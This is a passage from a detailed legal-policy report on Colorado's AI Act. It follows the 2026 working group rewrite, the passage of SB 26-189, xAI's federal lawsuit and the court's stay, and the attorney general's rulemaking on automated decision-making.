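The new duties were to begin on January 1, 2027, but the group made two mistakes in the transition. The whole act, including the repeal of the 2024 duties, took effect on that date. Read literally, the draft let the old duties begin on June 30, 2026, and run for six months. It also required the attorney general to finish the rules on December 31, the day before the power to write them began. Legislators could easily fix both mistakes, neither of which affected the compromise itself.

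### What the draft dropped

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* called the proposal a "near-total rewrite". It removed these parts of the 2024 act:

- the duty of reasonable care, with its presumption and affirmative defense;
- deployers' risk management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews;
- reports of discrimination to the attorney general;
- public website statements about high-risk systems;
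- the statement of principal reasons after an adverse decision;
- the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system;
- the definition of algorithmic discrimination.

The draft dropped the act's required assessments and reviews, which were the only provisions that made a business look for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the draft, a business's only reason to look would have been the risk of a lawsuit under other laws. Some accounts call the dropped requirements bias audits, but the act let deployers do the assessments and reviews themselves and did not require an outside auditor.

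Shook, Hardy & Bacon thought the loss of the affirmative defense mattered little to companies, because they need fewer defenses when the law's requirements are clear. This is a fair point, since a company can know whether it has posted a notice but can't be sure it has taken reasonable care.

### How the draft settled the task force's disagreements

The task force had listed seven areas of firm disagreement in February 2025. The table splits the last area, which combined the attorney general's rules with the start date, into two.

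| Issue | Business associations, December 2024 | Public Interest Coalition, December 2024 | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial factor | Narrow it; BSA wanted to cover only output that altered the outcome | Keep it broad or widen it | Output must be more than trivial and affect the outcome; rankings and scores can qualify |
| Duty of care | Limit it to known risks and make the presumption conclusive | Replace it with a ban on discriminatory systems | No duty and no new ban; existing discrimination law applies |
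| Small-business exemption | Keep the threshold of 50 employees, subject to review | Lower the threshold | No exemption by size |
| Opportunity to cure | 90 days | No such period, and a narrower defense | 90 days, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| Trade secrets | Protect other confidential information too | Delete the exemption if legislators reopened it | Exemption kept; the business must disclose that it is withholding something |
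| Appeals | Complaints to the attorney general | Human review and fuller explanations | Human review by the business where commercially reasonable |
| Attorney general's rules | Rules may not add to the law's requirements | Keep the existing power | Mandatory rules on adverse-decision notices; optional rules on other provisions |
| Start date | February 1, 2027 | No change from February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

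Businesses got the grace period they had requested and a start date within a month of the one they wanted. The coalition kept human review within each business, though in a weaker form, and defeated the request to send complainants to the attorney general instead. The trade-secret exemption changed little, although the draft would have allowed rules that also protected "other confidential or legally protected information" when a deployer described its technology. Businesses had asked for similar wording in 2024.

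The dispute over small businesses largely ended when the group removed the duties from which small firms had been exempt. Even with the exemption, a 20-person employer would have had to provide notices and appeals under the 2024 act. The group could therefore drop the exemption, as the coalition might have wished, without requiring anyone to run a risk program.

### The 60-person employer under the draft

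Under the draft, the employer with 300 applicants for five posts would have had much less to do than under the 2024 act. Its ranking software would still have counted as covered ADMT, but the employer could have given the advance notice by posting a statement and a link on its application page.

The employer would have to send the description and instructions to each of the other 295 applicants within 30 days of rejecting them. It could send nearly everyone the same letter, since it would not have to give individual reasons. Applicants could then ask what data the software had used. According to Marr (2026), in *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite*, they could also correct inaccurate data and request human review.

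The firm could probably handle ten requests for review, but if 200 applicants asked, it could argue that rereading every file was not commercially reasonable. Senate Bill 25-318 would have ended appeals once a job had no openings left. The draft had no such rule, but a reviewer who sided with an applicant after the firm had filled all five posts might have had nothing to offer.

The firm would not have had to check whether the ranking disfavored older people, and the vendor would not have had to report on its own tests for bias. If the ranking did discriminate, applicants could have sued under existing employment law, and the firm could not have defended itself by blaming the software or by showing that it had sent every notice. But applicants would first have had to suspect age bias after receiving a letter that gave no reasons.

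If the firm forgot to send 200 of the letters, it could have faced up to $4 million in penalties under the 2024 act. Under the draft, it could avoid any penalty by sending them within 90 days of the attorney general's notice, as long as the lapse was not knowing or repeated.

### Why the group replaced the act

About six weeks before the 2026 session, Rodriguez said he would ideally change nothing in the 2024 act, but accepted that a few provisions needed work. He mentioned fraud detection, reporting requirements, the attorney general's rules and the definition of consequential decisions. He recalled a task force member who had photographs of medical equipment on a website, and whose lawyer had said the act applied because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez thought the lawyer was wrong, but the story showed that the act needed clearer wording.

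Some members objected to the act's main duties, so clearer wording would not have satisfied them. Burrows told Coltrain and Klamann that the act imposed "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses" through its reporting requirements and broad definitions, and that it would have affected all of the dozens of companies his firm works with. The second claim was probably an exaggeration, since a company that made no covered decisions would have had few duties. Burrows praised the draft as "much more surgical".

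Gose objected on more practical grounds, telling The Gazette that small and medium-sized school districts did not have the money or staff to comply with the act. Under the draft, districts could handle notices and corrections through their existing procedures under FERPA, the federal law on student records. Most of what they do would no longer require much paperwork.

Polis stressed that the replacement would still give people advance notice, more information after an adverse decision, and a chance to correct errors and request human review. According to MeriTalk's *Revised Colorado AI Framework Wins Governor's Support*, his office said the group's purpose included making sure that Colorado was "not left on an island". That goal favored writing new terms rather than amending the old ones. As Mayer Brown observed, the draft resembled the rules on automated decisions in state privacy laws more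 than the EU's AI Act.

Some of the draft's text seems to come directly from a California regulation quoted by Arnold & Porter. Both exclude "web hosting, domain registration, networking, caching, website-loading" and then continue through nearly the same list, in the same order, to calculators, databases and spreadsheets. The draft did not include California's right to opt out of automated decisions.

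Members also had a drafting reason, though they did not stress it in public. Much of the 2024 act existed to support the duty of reasonable care, so most of the surrounding text had no purpose once negotiators agreed to remove that duty. Rodriguez's own August rewrite had already repealed the act's main duties and started again, so by October both sides had negotiated over a full replacement.

### Unanimous, with revisions

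Polis announced that the group had reached "unanimous agreement", but Coltrain and Klamann found that nearly every participant had voted for the framework with "targeted revisions", meaning that they wanted amendments, which could conflict. Burrows said he was one of the few who had supported the text as it stood. The Colorado Technology Association said its own yes vote was based on such revisions. Representative Titone told KUNC that the yes votes came with "many caveats", but considered the draft a good place to start (*AI policy group makes recommendations*, 2026).

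The vote was still important because the state ACLU, the Chamber and the technology association all backed the same text. In May 2025, no witness had supported Rodriguez's amending bill. But the vote did not prove that the public, or even all consumer advocates, accepted the terms, because Polis had chosen the group's members and other groups had not voted.

EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties organization, thought Colorado was giving up too much in the bill based on the draft. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) listed the duty of care, risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general as "important safety and testing requirements" that the state was removing. EPIC also objected that many of the businesses likely to use automated decisions were exempt, which was a fair description of the rules for hospitals and insurers. According to Reed Smith's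 *SB 26-189 Colorado Legislature Kicks Off CAIA Rewrite Race* (2026), witnesses at the bill's first hearing criticized the cure period, asked for fuller disclosures and argued that private lawsuits were necessary because the attorney general had limited resources.

Supporters replied that a rare mix of interest groups had spent six months on the compromise and that major changes could undo it. Molina called the framework "real progress toward fairer technology accountability". Dennis Dougherty of the state AFL-CIO, speaking for a coalition of labor and civic groups, was "cautiously optimistic" because the framework offered a way to hold both developers and businesses accountable.

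Consumer and labor groups' willingness to accept the draft makes more sense when compared with the August 2025 rewrite than with the 2024 act. Many of these groups had already supported the rewrite, which removed the duty of care, the assessments and appeals. Compared with that bill, they lost joint liability and some of the detail in the notices but regained human review. Federal pressure may also have made a compromise more attractive than a stricter law under attack. Trump's December 2025 order had named Colorado's act, and the day before the working group released its draft, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was working with House Republicans to block state AI laws.

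Rodriguez had not yet read the draft when Polis endorsed it. "The devil's in the details," he told KUNC. He wanted the law to have teeth, and said people should have access to the decision and a chance to correct it. The working group's members had not agreed on how to guide their text through the legislature, and Robinson described the path ahead as "clear as mud". Furman hoped they could stay united as others proposed amendments.

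## From the draft to the law of May 2026 and its unfinished rules

Nobody introduced the working group's text as a bill for more than six weeks after Polis endorsed it. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) warned that the legislature would adjourn on May 13 and that the disputes behind the earlier failures could still stop a rewrite.

Senator Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, twelve days before the session ended. Majority Leader Monica Duran and Assistant Majority Leader Jennifer Bacon sponsored it in the House, so all four lead sponsors belonged to the Democratic leadership. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows how quickly the bill moved.

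| Date | Stage | Vote | Amendments adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee | 5 to 0 | L.001, L.002 |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7 to 0 | J.001 |
| May 6 | Senate second reading | Passed | L.003, L.004 |
| May 7 | Senate third reading | 34 to 1 | None |
| May 8 | House Judiciary Committee | 11 to 0 | L.006 |
| May 8 | House Appropriations Committee | 10 to 1 | None |
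| May 8 | House second reading | Passed | Committee changes only |
| May 9 | House third reading | 57 to 6 | None |
| May 12 | Senate accepts the House changes and passes the bill again | 34 to 1 | None |

Polis signed the bill on May 14. It was the first he signed after the session, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

### What legislators changed in the draft

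Legislators kept the main terms of the March 2026 draft but shortened the period for fixing violations from 90 days to 60. They also made this period temporary, as Rodriguez had wanted. Until January 1, 2030, the attorney general must offer a chance to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. After that date, the 60-person employer that forgot to send 200 letters could be sued without warning.

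The draft required the attorney general to write rules only on the notices that follow an adverse decision. The 2026 act also requires rules on consumers' rights, according to the Colorado Department of Law, so the office has to explain how people can see their data, correct it and ask for human review. The final version includes an appropriation, which the title of the Colorado General Assembly's introduced bill did not mention.

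Legislators corrected only one of the draft's two mistakes about timing, by letting the attorney general begin writing rules at once.

### Why this bill passed

Lack of time does not explain the earlier failures very well. Senate Bill 25-318 had nine days to pass and failed in its first committee, while Senate Bill 26-189 had twelve days and never lost a vote.

The larger difference was that the interest groups had already bargained over the text. No witness had supported the May 2025 bill. When the Senate committee heard the new bill on May 5, 2026, the first witness, Anaya Robinson of the state ACLU, a member of the working group, supported it, according to the committee's official summary. Rodriguez had blamed the collapse of Senate Bill 25B-004 on technology companies' dislike of its liability rule. The working group had resolved that objection before legislators saw the new bill, which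 divided damages by fault.

The sponsors of the Colorado General Assembly's final act include legislators who had opposed each other over the earlier bills. Among them are Baisley, who had tried to repeal the 2024 act; Lindstedt, by then a senator, who had tried to delay it; and Titone and Lieder, who had both objected to the August delay.

Consumer groups may have had another reason to settle. In 2025, they could refuse a bad bill and expect the 2024 act to take effect as written. By May 1, 2026, the attorney general had agreed in court not to enforce that act for the time being, and the federal government was asking a judge to strike it down. A weaker law that the state might enforce could then have looked better to them than the 2024 act. This is an inference from the dates, and it can explain only the final votes, because the working group had agreed on its terms three weeks before anyone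 sued.

### xAI's case against the 2024 act

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued Attorney General Weiser on April 9, 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asked a federal court in Denver to declare the 2024 act unconstitutional and to stop Weiser from enforcing it against the company.

To bring the case, xAI had to argue that the act applied to it, because a court will not usually hear a challenge from a business that a law does not affect. xAI therefore described Grok as a high-risk system, because personnel staff can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it in underwriting. The act limited a developer's duty of care to "intended and contracted" uses, and it was less certain that these uses qualified.

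The company made four main arguments:

- **Speech.** The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination made an exception for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that a developer would have to tell disfavored discrimination from favored discrimination and change Grok's answers to match the state's views, which would violate the First Amendment.
- **Interstate commerce.** The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI, which has its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado, argued that the state was regulating work done elsewhere, at a cost far greater than any local benefit.
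- **Vagueness.** xAI argued that the act did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" or "historical discrimination", and left the attorney general to decide what they meant.
- **Equal protection.** xAI argued that the diversity exception wrote discrimination into law without sufficient justification.

The speech argument relied on a broad reading of the exception, which covered only the use of a system to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants. The passage xAI quoted omits that condition. The act also regulated Grok only as a tool for decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, so it probably would not have changed most of the chatbot's answers. But xAI could fairly say that the act compelled another kind of speech, because it required developers to publish statements about their products' risks.

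The commerce argument was harder to make after 2023, when the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The vagueness argument had better support, because Colorado's own agencies had disagreed about which of their systems the act covered.

xAI also quoted the law's official critics. It cited the "reservations" in Polis's signing letter, the June 2024 promise to revise the act and Weiser's remark in August 2025 that the law was "really problematic" and needed fixing. Such remarks do not make a law unconstitutional, but they would have been awkward for Weiser, who would have had to defend it.

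### The Justice Department joins

The United States asked to join the case on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He had little choice, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the US attorney general certifies as of general public importance. The order allowing it to join, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, is therefore not evidence of the strength of either side's arguments.

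The federal complaint focused on equal protection. It argued that the act would make businesses watch for disparities between groups and correct them "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness", and that businesses would then adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid liability. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected to both the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and the diversity exception. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate added that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". President Trump had made much the same claim in the December 2025 executive order.

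The federal government's argument about incentives had some merit, but employers have faced similar pressure under federal law since *Griggs v. Duke Power*. If that pressure made Colorado's act unconstitutional, a long-standing part of federal employment law could be unconstitutional for the same reason.

### A pause that the state agreed to

Attorney General Weiser's answer to the suit was due on June 12, but on April 24 his office joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the office told the court that it would not write rules or enforce the act until the legislative session ended, and that enforcement would also wait until any resulting rulemaking was complete.

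Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27. The two-page order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), is often described as blocking the law, but the judge did not rule on whether the act was constitutional. The order made the parties' agreement binding on these terms:

- The attorney general may not investigate or pursue violations of the 2024 act, or of any law from the 2026 session that amends or replaces it, if they occur on or before the fourteenth day after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
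- xAI must file that request, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.
- All other deadlines wait until the court has ruled on the request.

The order forbids enforcement of the act for "alleged violations" in general, so it protects the 60-person employer as well as xAI, the company that sued. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described a narrower agreement not to enforce the act against xAI.

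Because the order depends on when a violation occurs, the attorney general cannot wait for the ruling and then punish earlier conduct. Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act, so a business that ignores it in January 2027 would face no penalty under it for that month unless the court changes the order. Lawsuits under existing discrimination law can continue.

The pause has no fixed end date. The 28 days do not begin until the attorney general adopts final rules, and the order does not cover what happens if xAI decides not to continue. In that case, one of the parties would presumably have to ask the court to end the pause.

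xAI might have reason to drop the case, or at least to rewrite most of it. The working group's text had removed the duty of reasonable care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exception, which were the main targets of both complaints. The company could still argue that Colorado compels speech by requiring developers to document their products' risks and limitations, or that the new terms are vague. When the Clearinghouse updated its copy of the docket on November 16, the last entry concerned a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2. The state had filed no answer and xAI had not requested an injunction.

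### Two meanings of "materially influence"

The Colorado attorney general's office took informal comments until July 13 and filed draft rules on August 11, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules also cover a separate 2026 law on chatbots.

The most important question was when a system "materially influences" a decision. The statute excludes an output that is only a "de minimis" (trivial) factor. In August the Department of Law asked the public to choose between two definitions.

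Under Standard 1, a factor would be de minimis only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A factor could still count even if others mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor would be de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor", which could be the case when other information played a significantly larger role. The department had brought back the disputed phrase from the 2024 act, this time to narrow the law's reach.

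Both standards presumed that a system had influenced a decision if it scored or ranked a person, the decision-maker looked at the result or used it to screen files, and the decision was consistent with the result. The business could try to prove otherwise. For the employer with 300 applicants, the two standards would probably work as follows.

| What the hiring manager does | Does the act apply under Standard 1? | Does it apply under Standard 2? |
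|---|---|---|
| Reads only the 20 top-ranked applications and rejects the other 280 people unread | Yes | Yes |
| Sees a low score, studies the whole application and rejects the person | Probably | Probably not, if the application itself supports the decision and the manager has the necessary knowledge and authority |
| Records a decision before seeing the score | Probably not | Probably not |

The choice matters most in the second case. A manager who has seen a low score may read the application less generously, and neither the manager nor the applicant can easily tell whether this has happened. The careful reading would count as evidence of independence under Standard 2, but under Standard 1 it would matter more whether the manager had decided before seeing the score.

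The department chose Standard 2 in its revised draft of October 6, according to Crenshaw, who welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. This gave businesses the narrower definition, but they still had to overcome the presumption. That requirement partly addresses the Public Interest Coalition's earlier concern that companies would secretly decide their software was not covered.

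### What a rejected applicant could learn

The revised draft would require businesses to disclose more to consumers. After an adverse decision, a business would have to name the sources of its data, including specific data brokers, courts, schools and former employers. The rules would presume that the business knew where its vendors got their information.

A person who asked for their data would also receive the system's final score, rank or prediction. The 60-person employer would have to tell applicants who asked what their rank was, such as 212th, as well as telling applicants that software had ranked them. If other companies held the relevant data, the employer would have 15 days to list them, describe what each one held and explain how to contact them about the data.

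These details would restore some of what consumer groups had given up in the working group. The applicant would know the result and the sources but might still not know why the software ranked 211 other people higher.

The August notice raised two further questions that the statute had left open. The first was who must give the required notices when a business relies on software that somebody else runs. If a staffing agency ranks candidates and an employer hires from its list, the applicants may deal only with the agency, while the employer makes the decision. The second was whether developers should have to disclose how they tested a product, what they found, or that they had not tested it. The working group had dropped the duty to describe tests for discrimination, but a rule on "known limitations" could restore part of it.

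### The October 26 hearing

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups asked the attorney general on October 26 to reconsider the rules. They complained that the rules conflicted with existing laws and left too little time to prepare. The department had planned to publish its revised draft by September 23 but published it on October 6, less than three weeks before the hearing.

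The Chamber wanted the duties under the rules to begin at least twelve months after final publication, so in late 2027 at the earliest. Alternatively, it suggested a grace period or a staged start in which the most important duties, such as human review, came first. The department had kept the start date of January 1, 2027. In its cover letter, it offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted.

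Crenshaw replied that such a statement would not bind the attorney general later and did not define those violations. The objection was stronger than usual because Weiser's second and last term ends in January 2027, and the successor elected in November can abandon the policy. The court's order is more durable because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, so the case passes to his successor.

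But the attorney general probably could not have granted the whole request. The legislature put the January date in the statute, and a state agency cannot normally change a statute by rule. The Chamber seemed to recognize this, because it asked the department to say on the record if it lacked that power.

The Chamber also asked for an estimate of what the rules would cost, which was reasonable after two years of argument over poorly supported figures. Colorado gives anyone five days after the state publishes proposed rules to request a cost-benefit analysis. Crenshaw wrote that the department had still not provided any quantitative analysis.

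The Chamber wanted to change the definition of material influence by removing the part of the presumption based on whether the decision matched the software's output. It argued that agreement alone does not prove influence, since a trained reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons. This is logically sound, but the presumption exists because only the business can say what its manager was thinking. The rules let the business produce that evidence. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to find it.

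The Chamber also proposed that businesses name only categories of data sources, such as "public records", and withhold the scores. It feared that people could use the scores to work out how a fraud or credit model works. That risk is real for a bank that screens thousands of transactions but seems small for an employer ranking 300 applicants.

EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. They considered the draft a positive step, but EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of its provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

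### January 1, 2027

As of November 20, the new duties were still due to start on January 1, 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The attorney general must adopt the required rules by the same date, and they were apparently still unfinished. The legislature would need a special session to delay the duties again before they begin. Polis leaves office in January, so a new governor would decide whether to sign any later change.

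California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law, so companies that operate in both states will have to follow two definitions of a covered system. California covers a system only if it substantially replaces human judgment, whereas Colorado also covers one that guides or assists a decision if it materially influences the result. California's rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Colorado has no minimum size, so a 60-person employer is more likely to have duties there.

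That employer should have its notices ready on January 1, but the state will not be able to penalize it that day. If the attorney general adopted the rules on December 31, xAI would have until January 28 to ask for an injunction. If the judge then ruled on April 30, the state could pursue only violations that occurred on or after May 15, 2027.
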